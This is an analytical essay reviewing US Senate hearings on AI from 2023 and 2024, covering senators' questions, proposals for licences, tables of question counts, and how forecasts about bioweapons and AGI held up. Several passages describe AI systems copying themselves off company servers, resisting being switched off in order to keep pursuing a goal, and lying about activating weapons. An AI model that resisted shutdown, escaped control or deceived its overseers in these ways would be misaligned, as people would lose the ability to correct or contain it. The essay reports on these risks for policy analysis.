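Senators spent far more time on remedies than on the problems those remedies were meant to address. The count in the second-to-last row is a little low, because two of the questions counted under rules began from an extreme danger. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, and then to propose two or three reforms. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked what kind of scheme could deal with AGI. Moving both questions to the second-to-last row would double its count to four, or 7 percent.

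Late in the hearing, Marcus pointed out that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the focus on current risks was appropriate, but asked senators to make time for long-term risks too.

Hawley's closing list of harms also left out the danger of AI that people cannot control, although Kennedy had raised the possibility of AI killing everyone and Altman had suggested testing whether models can copy themselves. Hawley named lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour, manipulation of opinions and damage to elections, and asked, "Did I miss anything?" Without waiting for an answer, he turned to an open letter that, he said, called for a six-month halt to any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying it covered only systems like GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4. Hawley accepted the correction and asked each witness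 in turn whether they would pause. Altman answered that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

### A cloned voice and a paper about opinion polls

Several senators had tried the technology for themselves. The imitation of Blumenthal's voice that opened the hearing came from software trained on his Senate speeches. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. He had recognized the main risk of voice cloning, which is that a stranger can make an official appear to say anything. Blumenthal had also asked ChatGPT why it chose its themes, and it cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights. He called this "apparent reasoning" impressive. The word "apparent" was accurate, because a model's explanation of its own answer is also generated text and may not describe how it produced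 the answer.

Amy Klobuchar, who then chaired the committee in charge of election rules, had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota. The tweet sent voters to "1234 Elm Street", a made-up address. Her test showed that a fluent answer can be false and harmful. In both demonstrations, the danger came from people misusing a chatbot or trusting it too much, which was also true of most of the harm GPT-4 could cause.

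Hawley instead brought a research paper, *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took BERT, a much weaker language model than GPT-4, and trained it further on a week of coronavirus articles from one news outlet, such as CNN or Fox News. They then turned a survey question into a sentence with a gap, such as "closing most businesses is [blank] in order to address the outbreak." If the original model gives the word "necessary" a probability of *p*₀ and the retrained model gives it *p*₁, the basic score is *p*₁ / *p*₀. A score above 1 means that the outlet's articles made the word more likely. The researchers also added up the probabilities of synonyms, then compared the scores with survey answers from the outlet's audience.

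On questions about COVID-19 the correlation was 0.458, where 1 would be a perfect match. A straight-line relationship with that correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. On questions about the economy the correlation was 0.104, which accounts for about 1 percent. Hawley told the witnesses that such models predict opinion "with remarkable accuracy". Chu and colleagues had given that claim some support by writing of "surprising fidelity", but they also warned that their studies did not measure cause and effect. They did not test whether a campaign could use the predictions to move voters. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cautions that polling many models cannot replace asking real people.

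Hawley's worry was sounder than the evidence he gave for it. Altman said that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns. Marcus thought the risk was worse than Hawley had described, because a chatbot could shift people's views directly in conversation, perhaps without anyone intending it.

### The printing press, the atom bomb and the telephone

In his opening statement, Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". Altman chose the hopeful comparison and spoke of a "printing press moment". Hawley's contrast conveys the stakes and raises a real political question about who will hold the power. However, a press and a bomb both do nothing until a person uses them, so neither comparison covers the danger Altman described in his old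 blog post, a system that pursues a goal of its own.

Durbin came closer to that issue when he asked whether AI was "a quantitative change in technology or a qualitative change". He recalled the telephones in the sitcom *Seinfeld*, which look comically old next to modern ones, and wondered whether even that change had been profound. Experts had told him that the change with AI was qualitative. If they were right, Congress could not simply leave the subject to existing agencies, so Durbin was right to call this the starting point. But he never asked the witnesses what made AI different. He asked instead why companies now wanted rules and who could enforce them abroad.

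Marcus had proposed an international body for AI safety research, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Durbin also misunderstood this comparison, taking CERN to be "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose". CERN runs experiments and has no policing role. Altman soon mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and fitted Durbin's question better. The mistake mattered slightly, because a shared laboratory and an inspectorate would need different powers.

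### The lesson senators took from social media

Nine of the 13 senators mentioned social media by name, usually as a mistake not to repeat. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". Courthouse News centered its report on this idea. A HeraldNet column, *Can Senate trust OpenAI chief's pledge to work on guardrails?*, took a more skeptical view of the senators' "self-flagellating" and predicted that they would probably pass no serious reforms. Two years later, Marcus (2025) wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that almost nothing discussed at the hearing had happened, and that there was no national or international AI agency.

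The comparison was most useful on business incentives. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told Altman that companies that make money from screen time design their products to hold everyone's attention, including children's, and advised him to get "way ahead of this issue". Altman replied that OpenAI did not sell advertising and was so short of chips that it would prefer people to use ChatGPT less. Cory Booker then asked whether OpenAI would ever turn to advertising. Altman said, "I wouldn't say never." Booker's question was sharp because Altman's reassurance depended on a business model he could change.

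The comparison was less reliable on the law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from lawsuits over what its users post. Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, gave the example of a billboard, where the victim of a slander can sue its author but not the company that owns the billboard. He did not want AI companies to have the same protection, and Altman was not asking for it. The old rule fits chatbots badly because a chatbot writes the slander itself, and Marcus pointed to this "fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content".

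Altman also told Klobuchar that people use ChatGPT by themselves, and that a false tweet written with its help still has to spread through social media. Congress might therefore need rules for models, which apply when the tweet is written, as well as rules for platforms, which apply when it spreads.

A bigger difference is speed. Social media's harm built up over years, in plain view of parents, teachers and researchers. But a company could train a model that helps someone make a new biological weapon before any outsider knows about it, and a single use could be a disaster. The advice to act sooner than last time is sensible, but it doesn't include looking inside a company before it releases anything.

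The comparison with social media could have led senators to alignment. A program that chooses posts to get the most clicks may harm the people who click, which is a simple example of a system pursuing a badly chosen goal. Hawley came close to this point when he imagined an AI that knew exactly what would hold each person's attention. But he treated it as a problem of companies chasing money and did not go on to ask what the system itself would learn to do.

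### Altman's proposal for licences

Altman wanted the government to consider licences or registration "for development and release of AI models above a crucial threshold of capabilities". In his written testimony he added that companies should test such models internally and externally and publish the results, that a broad group of experts should keep the standards up to date, and that other countries should take part. When Kennedy asked what he would do as "king for a day", Altman gave a more practical answer, proposing a new agency to grant and revoke licences, tests for dangerous abilities that models would have to pass, and independent auditors to check the results.

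Graham liked the idea at once. He said that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, and that AI should have a regulator "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Marcus agreed, but Montgomery did not, because IBM wanted "precision regulation", under which existing agencies would regulate particular uses of AI and apply the strictest rules to the riskiest ones. Graham interrupted her repeatedly and said he could not understand how anyone could oppose an agency for such a transformative technology. Hirono made the better objection that a general-purpose tool is hard to sort by its use, because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud.

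Hirono's questioning also showed that Altman's proposal was narrow. She said that labelling AI-made images did not require "an entire licensing scheme". Altman agreed and explained that licences were meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time. ChatGPT as senators knew it might not have needed one. Other senators spoke more broadly. Graham had asked about "these tools you're creating", and Peter Welch of Vermont said that nobody should build an AI system without a licence. Altman praised Welch's comparison with nuclear reactors without mentioning the difference in scope, so he and the senators were partly agreeing to different things.

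Ossoff did the most to make the proposal specific. He said any law would have to define what it covered, and asked Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman offered two methods. The easier was to license models that took more than a certain amount of compute to train. That threshold would have to change over time, because if a better method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a fixed threshold misses models as powerful as those it used to cover. Altman preferred to define the capabilities themselves. He wanted to send a considered list later, but Ossoff asked him to name some anyway, and he suggested the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. Ossoff then asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only its use, and Altman said both. Ossoff based each question on the previous answer and showed a good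 grasp of the problem of drafting such a law.

A threshold based on abilities needs tests, and Kennedy asked about them in writing after the hearing. At the hearing, Altman had told him that OpenAI looked for signs that a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate", meaning copy itself and escape from the company's computers. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then spent his remaining time on who could run the agency and how much Altman earned. His written questions asked for a list of the dangerous-capability tests and "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before release. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) enclosed OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-4 and explained that an internal board reviewed the most novel models, and that the company sometimes set numerical targets and sometimes made a broader judgement. He gave no list of required tests. Licensing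 works for reactors because engineers broadly know what a safe reactor looks like, but in 2023 nobody knew what a safe model far beyond GPT-4 would look like.

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked the most technical question about safety. He contrasted two ways to stop a model from producing harmful content, which were having people label bad examples for it to learn from and giving it written principles, an approach called constitutional AI. His description was correct. When Altman talked at length about releasing products gradually, Coons twice returned him to the question, and Altman said that giving models values at the start was extremely important. Coons then asked whose values those should be, and warned that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party. He did not ask whether a model would really adopt the values it was given. Soon afterwards, Marcus told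 Hirono that nobody knew how to build a system that understands harm in its full meaning.

Senators also saw why an agency might fail. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, warned that companies' scientists would "run circles around" regulators who lacked expertise. Marcus feared that costly rules would shut out small competitors while changing nothing at the large companies. Altman said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

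Hawley expected the industry to capture any agency and wanted a federal right to sue AI companies instead. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't sue already. Marcus objected that lawsuits would be too slow. Hawley replied, "you think it'd be slower than Congress?" Marcus said that in some ways they would be, because a case can take ten years or more. As Hawley said, the threat of damages can make a company careful in advance. But it works best when a victim can sue and the company can pay, and neither might be able to after the disasters Altman had in mind.

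Marcus later reported that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law around the time Altman was asking senators for regulation. By May 2025, Altman was resisting such rules in Washington too.

### Copyright, concentration and trust

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, raised the concerns of Nashville's songwriters. She asked who would own a song made with AI, how OpenAI would pay artists and whether it would promise not to train on their work without consent. Altman said that creators should have control and should benefit, but he did not promise to seek their consent. Blackburn was well informed about the music business but less so about OpenAI. She treated Jukebox, an old research project that generated music, as a current product. She also praised OpenAI for deciding not to train its models on consumer data, but the company had excluded only the data that business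 customers sent through its API. It could still train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. Altman did not correct her, and he described the policy accurately only when Blumenthal later asked about privacy.

Blumenthal returned to copyright in his only written question to Altman, asking how AI systems should compensate people whose work goes into training. Altman replied that models learn patterns in language and "are not designed to repeat or even store" their training texts. The word "designed" leaves open how much they memorise anyway. Marcus had described that question at the hearing as part of the biggest scientific puzzle about these models.

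Booker focused mainly on corporate power. He noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic, and he doubted promises to democratise AI because the models took so much "power, energy, resources" to build. Altman accepted that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models, but saw a benefit in governments having fewer companies to watch. Booker understood the economics correctly. He was less critical of Altman himself, whose values he called "compelling".

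Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, and Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI and was doing the job because he loved it. Marcus later said that Altman had failed to mention an indirect stake through the start-up investor Y Combinator. Marcus was a harsh critic of Altman by then, but at the hearing he had been charmed, as the senators were, and had vouched for Altman's sincerity.

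### The witnesses' forecasts

The witnesses gave senators little help in judging how long they had to prepare. Marcus said that AGI was not close and that "maybe let's say it's 50 years". Altman told Hirono that it might take a long time, and later said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" off. His public forecasts soon became bolder. In September 2024, he thought superintelligence might be just "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024); 3,000 days would run to late 2032. By June 2025, he was saying that humanity was close to it (The Washington Times, 2025).

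Marcus's estimate of 50 years now looks much too long, since leading models were finishing day-long software tasks only three and a half years later. He did better on self-improving AI, which he said might advance a lot in two years or in 20, and by late 2026 AI was already helping to build its successors. A senator who believed Marcus, the panel's leading sceptic, still had a decent reason in 2023 to put elections and fraud first. Blumenthal's hunch that the danger was closer than people thought has held up better than Marcus's estimate.

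Altman's optimism about work is harder to judge, but he may not have told senators everything he thought. According to PYMNTS's *Senator Grills OpenAI CEO*, Senator Gary Peters said in May 2025 that Altman had privately spoken of AI eliminating up to 70 percent of jobs. Blumenthal's fear about jobs was therefore closer to Altman's private opinion than Altman's public answer suggested.

Marcus's most accurate warning was about AI agents. He told Hirono that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model write code and use the internet, and that an outside body should check such tools for security problems before release. Hirono was running out of time and turned to Montgomery. Marcus repeated the warning to Blumenthal, adding that such systems might one day order equipment or chemicals, but Blumenthal moved on to people who use AI to do harm. No senator asked Marcus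 about the warning. A little over three years later, the Senate held a hearing because AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

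## July and September 2023: senators hear warnings about catastrophic risk

On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman's appearance, Blumenthal's subcommittee returned to the dangers Altman had left vague. It heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who all thought AI could cause a catastrophe and wanted the government to act before it did. In May, Blumenthal had taken Altman's warning to be about jobs. This time he had read the witnesses' written testimony, and he opened with the possibility of human extinction. Jon Ossoff, who had questioned Altman carefully in May, was one of the five senators present, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's record contains no remarks by him.

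### What the three witnesses warned of

Amodei spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons. He said that making one involves steps that nobody can learn from Google or a textbook, and that the scarcity of people with the necessary expertise helps prevent attacks. Anthropic had studied the problem with biosecurity experts for six months and found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued for another two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all of them, enabling many more people to carry out large attacks. The danger he described came from people misusing an AI system that did what they asked.

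Bengio and Russell were more concerned about systems that might not do what people asked. Bengio said he and other leading researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He listed four factors that governments could influence: who has access to a system, how well its goals match human values, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. For example, a capable system with badly chosen goals is less dangerous if few people can use it and it has no internet connection.

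Russell had spent a decade studying how people can "maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves". He called the central difficulty the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Similarly, an AI system may pursue the objective its makers wrote down instead of the one they had in mind, as when social media algorithms built to win clicks learned to manipulate users. With language models, he said, nobody knows what the objectives are. He wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and a power to force dangerous systems off the market.

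### How Blumenthal used the testimony

Blumenthal called the warnings "a siren blaring." He then asked about the 2024 election, explaining that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election, and the answers took up the rest of his turn.

In the second round, Blumenthal described an AI system that might, on its own, develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply, and said that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Amodei had given two to three years for biological misuse and expected truly autonomous systems somewhat later, so Blumenthal had probably applied the forecast for misuse to autonomous AI. But he did understand that the dangers had different causes. He asked about countermeasures against malicious people, mistakes by AI and "malign operation of AI itself".

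Blumenthal's opening statement had mentioned a system "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". A system may learn to resist without being programmed to, because it cannot achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, if it is switched off. Russell could have explained this, but Blumenthal never asked why a machine would resist.

Blumenthal asked better questions about what companies and regulators should do. He knew that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models for self-replication, and he asked whether the law should require a way to shut a system down, which Microsoft called "safety brakes". Amodei agreed. He expected some systems to pass testing and later prove dangerous, so there also had to be a way to recall them. Blumenthal then brought up Auto-GPT, which Marcus had warned him about in May. Amodei said that such agents did not work very well yet but might be "a taste of the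 future". Blumenthal also asked whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, as in aviation, and the witnesses nodded.

He had followed one line of thought through several answers, but he missed that a company may not be able to withdraw a model that has copied itself to someone else's computers, as it could one running on its own. Blumenthal had just raised the possibility of a model "spreading like a virus", and nobody explained how a recall would stop it.

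Towards the end, Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's biosecurity experts with the graduate students who, he said, had run the same tests for another company. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei thought that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but that the rules should also change as people learned which tests worked. Blumenthal had turned a detail of the biological warning into a possible rule, though he had not worked it all out on the spot, since he mentioned discussing the testing with Amodei privately.

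He also gave a fair summary of the argument over open-weight models, whose published parameters help researchers but also let people remove safeguards. Amodei added that a company running its own model can monitor it and cut off users who misuse it, but can do neither once it has published the parameters.

Blumenthal was much quicker to dismiss a pause in AI development. He said he did not think one would happen, which proved correct, and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. Two of his witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the open letter calling for a pause, but he missed a chance to learn why when he went straight on to ask which countries were closest to the United States in AI.

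### Where the subject changed

In his second round of questions, Josh Hawley cited Amodei's advice to secure the AI supply chain and asked where most of the chips were made. Amodei named TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Hawley then asked about banning components from China. Amodei was more worried about technology leaving the United States, such as trained models that criminals or foreign governments might steal.

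Hawley asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Russell said that the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble", and that he understood there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories if China invaded. Hawley pointed out that this would be the best case. He understood how heavily frontier AI depended on Taiwan, but he proposed decoupling from China, which would not by itself replace Taiwan's factories.

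Amodei then connected chips to his main warning, saying that new factories might take five to seven years, while some very dangerous uses of AI were two to three years away. Hawley replied, "Yes. Good," and turned to a newspaper report about workers in Kenya who had earned as little as $1.46 an hour screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT.

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations. Amodei wanted tests and restraints in place by 2025 or 2026 and said that otherwise "we're going to have a really bad time". Hawley thanked the witnesses and asked whether AI companies should pay people for their data. He had now heard the deadline twice without asking what it was based on or what would have to be ready by then.

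In his opening statement, Hawley had said "the true nightmare" was that one, two or three corporations might control AI and become governments unto themselves. Bengio later described a related danger, in which a democratic country gains sole control of superhuman AI and then stops being a democracy. Hawley could have used this to connect his distrust of large companies with the witnesses' warnings, but he did not take it up.

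Amy Klobuchar said at the start that she was most interested in elections, and she kept to fake political videos, telephone scams and researchers' access to social media data. When Amodei told her it was already illegal to trick a grandmother by imitating her granddaughter's voice, she was not satisfied because scammers do it anyway. Marsha Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. She then asked him how songwriters would make a living, and he said he was not really an expert on copyright.

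Blackburn also complained that the singer Martina McBride had refreshed a country playlist on Spotify 13 times before a song by a woman came up. That is a fair complaint about a program that recommends existing songs, but Blackburn conflated that program with AI that writes new ones. Neither she nor Klobuchar asked about biological weapons or loss of control.

### What two senators put in their framework

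In early September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for an AI law. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. The outline, which is in AGORA's database of AI policies as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" to register with an independent oversight body. In May, Altman had said that licences were meant for systems approaching AGI, so the senators' threshold was lower than his.

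| Proposal at the July hearing | Who made it | In the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Amodei | Yes, as a condition of a licence |
| Licences and independent audits | Bengio | Yes |
| Keeping advanced chips and models from adversaries | Amodei | Yes, through export controls and sanctions |
| Reporting serious failures | Blumenthal | Yes, with a public database |
| Telling people when they are dealing with a machine | Russell | Yes |
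| Public money for better ways to test models | Amodei | No |
| Research on defences against rogue AI | Bengio | No |
| A kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into computers | Russell | No |
| Forced recall of systems that break the rules | Russell | No |

Blumenthal and Hawley had learned a good deal about how to regulate companies. They wrote much less about the dangers that the July witnesses most wanted to prevent, and their text mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. It uses the phrase "safety brakes", but its examples are telling people when AI makes decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review. These rights would help someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but they would not stop an AI system from copying itself.

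The omissions would matter more in a finished bill than in a short outline. Some of the framework's proposals also came from earlier work, since Blumenthal had listed licences, testing and transparency before the July witnesses spoke. But he said in September that he could tie the proposals to specific comments by witnesses, and the record supports this for several of them.

### Can anyone contain a powerful model?

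Blumenthal and Hawley discussed the framework on 12 September with William Dally of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Much of the hearing concerned other subjects, including children's use of Microsoft's chatbot, the company's research centres in China, and false stories that spread after the Maui wildfire. John Kennedy said most senators knew little about AI beyond a general impression that it could do people a great deal of good "if it doesn't make our lives worse first".

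Blumenthal challenged Dally's claim that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction, saying that "science fiction has a way of coming true". He slightly misquoted Dally as calling autonomous AI science fiction, and Dally corrected him, pointing out that self-driving cars are autonomous. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Dally then argued that an AI model takes an input and produces an output, which can do no harm unless someone connects it to something harmful. He said that people should therefore keep a human between the model and the action in any critical use.

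This is sensible advice for running a power grid. As an argument that AI will stay under control, it assumes that everyone with a powerful model will follow it, even though removing the human can save time and money. Auto-GPT was already connecting a model's output to the internet. Blumenthal had asked about it in July but did not bring it up with Dally. He was keeping to five-minute turns and handed over to Hawley.

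Ossoff came closest to exposing the weakness in Dally's argument, apparently without intending to. He asked Smith whether a model should need a licence because it was among the most powerful of the moment or because it reached a fixed level of capability. Smith imagined a small model that did only four things well, one of which was helping to create a virus. A rule that covered only the largest models would miss it. Ossoff then asked whether the licence would be for training a model, selling it or using it. Smith mostly favoured a licence to release a model, much as regulators certify a new Boeing aircraft before airlines fly it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that licensing AI developers would first require clear definitions.

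Next, Ossoff asked how any of this could work without international law, since a dangerous model is easy to move once someone has trained it. Dally agreed that most models would fit on a large USB drive. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes up about 350 gigabytes, which would fit. Dally added that people could train models in a data centre anywhere in the world, so governments could effectively regulate only their use. But if anyone can carry a model away, nobody can make sure that each new owner keeps a human in charge. No senator raised this objection, although it followed from Dally's own testimony.

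Ossoff also saw a drawback to strict enforcement, which might require monitoring data across the whole internet. Blumenthal pointed out another loophole: most AI companies rent their computing power, so a foreign buyer who cannot import chips might rent them from an American cloud provider instead. Smith had suggested requiring providers to know who their customers are, as banks do, and Blumenthal applied the idea to export controls.

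### How the biological weapons forecast turned out

Amodei's two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The best experiment on the question took place at the start of that period. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus common in gene therapy. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

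Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent versus 55 percent), but that difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

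The trial is evidence against the idea that AI could turn a beginner into a capable virologist by the summer of 2025. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They warn against treating the results as a worst case, and better models have come out since the trial.

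Anthropic's own assessments became more worrying during the same period. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give substantial help to people with basic technical training (*System card*, 2025). By 2026 the company was using two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

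In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the underlying model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the card. Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in July, exactly three years after the hearing.

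Amodei's forecast has therefore held up fairly well as a warning about risk. By his deadline, Anthropic was treating its best models as able to give beginners serious help with known weapons. But that judgment came from Amodei's own company and was partly a precaution. Nobody has shown that AI can supply every missing step, and the trial suggests that practical skill was still a large obstacle in 2025. A senator who acted on the warning in 2023 would have been preparing for a real problem, though perhaps one arriving a little more slowly than Amodei feared.

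His less dramatic request, for public money to improve testing, looks even wiser in hindsight. He had told Blumenthal that if nobody could measure the risks, regulation would "all be a rubber stamp". In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 after concluding that it did not reach CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that this conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get expert-level help from the model and judged that its help fell short of that level.

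## September 2024: former insiders testify about AGI

A year after hearing from Dally and Smith, Blumenthal's subcommittee invited four people who had left leading AI companies. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and William Saunders resigned from its research staff in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had started an "Ethical AI" team at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on elections and responsible AI at Meta. All four wanted Congress to regulate the industry, but only Toner and Saunders made AGI their main subject.

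### What Toner and Saunders said about AGI

Toner chose to discuss AGI because she thought it was the subject on which company insiders and policymakers differed most. She wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that people in Washington often dismissed it as "a science-fiction pipe dream" or a marketing ploy. Inside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four other companies, it was a serious goal, and many of the people pursuing it thought success could end in disaster. Some thought it could lead to human extinction, and others thought people could slowly hand decisions over to machines until they no longer controlled their own future.

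Toner told senators that nobody had a sound way to measure how close AGI was or how dangerous a given model might be. She called current safety methods "bandaids" that were unlikely to hold as systems became smarter. Competition pushed companies to set a launch date first and then fit the safety work in before it. Companies often argued that the science was too young for regulation. Toner paraphrased this as saying that they did not know how their systems worked or how to make them safe, but promised to be "extra, extra safe".

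Her evidence for the gap came mostly from her two and a half years on OpenAI's board and her many contacts in the industry. She also quoted executives, including Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Executives have a reason to exaggerate, because investors like powerful products, but that does not explain why employees would say the same things in private. The disbelief she described was easy to find. Dally had told the same subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction, and Leach was still treating the prospect as hype in 2026.

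Saunders had worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment team, later called Superalignment, which looked for ways to help people understand and control AI. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to build AGI, and that someone could plausibly succeed "in as little as three years". As a teenager, he had trained for years for the programming competition in which o1 had just reached gold-medal level, a better result than his own.

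He warned that AGI might carry out cyberattacks by itself or help people create new biological weapons, and said o1 could already help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He also said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal OpenAI's best models, including GPT-4.

Saunders resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. The leaders of the Superalignment team had left after struggling to get the resources they needed, and the team no longer existed. Saunders told Blumenthal that OpenAI often promised customers a release date and only then worked out how much safety testing it had time for. People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and those who stayed may have been less worried. However, Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board, described the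 same habit.

At the end of the hearing, Saunders estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something that could be "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, though he thought it would probably take longer. That three-year period ends in September 2027. Even the short estimate looks reasonable given what leading models can now do, though people still dispute whether any of them meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

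### Why Mitchell and Harris had other priorities

Mitchell's worries went back to 2015, when she showed an AI system photographs of an oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people. The system produced a comment about how great it was, because its training data was full of cheerful captions. In written testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, she argued that developers should study how training data affects a model's behaviour, and she called "general purpose" AI a myth. At the hearing she said she did not know what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence. She suggested building models for specific tasks instead, which would be easier to test and control.

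Mitchell wrote that a model might activate weapons and lie about it, but that this was most likely if the training data contained something similar. Saunders had attributed the risk of deception to how rewards work in training, which cleaner data would not change. The two explanations call for different research, but no senator asked the witnesses to compare them. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, came close when he asked Mitchell why the link between inputs and outputs mattered. She compared training to baking a cake without knowing what each ingredient does, and his time ran out soon afterwards.

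Harris had spent his career on bias, election deepfakes and, more recently, harm to children. He mainly argued that voluntary promises fail because a company that behaves responsibly loses customers to a less careful rival. He recommended licences, liability and "provenance", meaning ways to tell whether AI produced a piece of content. He had also attended conferences at Stuart Russell's laboratory with hundreds of computer scientists who were trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and found that they wanted nearly the same laws as he did.

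### How the questions divided

Seven senators asked roughly 26 questions in Hendrix's transcript, counted the same way as the May 2023 questions. The "other" column covers licences, liability, notices to consumers, government expertise, testing, open-weight models, privacy, pay for journalists and competition with China.

| Senator | AGI and loss of control | Whistle-blowers | Elections and deepfakes | Children | Company conduct | Other |
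|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Hawley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Durbin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kennedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Klobuchar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Padilla | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blackburn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 11 |

Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn each asked one question about AGI, and the other five senators asked none. One of Blumenthal's questions about company conduct could arguably count as another about AGI. He read out a complaint by Jan Leike, the former head of Superalignment, that OpenAI was not preparing properly for its next models, and asked whether the witnesses agreed. Saunders replied that companies would need a way to handle models smarter than the people supervising them. Blumenthal asked the other witnesses for comments and did not return to the point.

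Coverage of the hearing suggested that members asked more about AGI than they did. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* led with AGI. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, listed AGI's dangers in warfare and bioweapons among the concerns that lawmakers expressed in their questioning. But Blumenthal made the remarks about warfare in his opening statement, and Saunders, a witness, brought up biological weapons.

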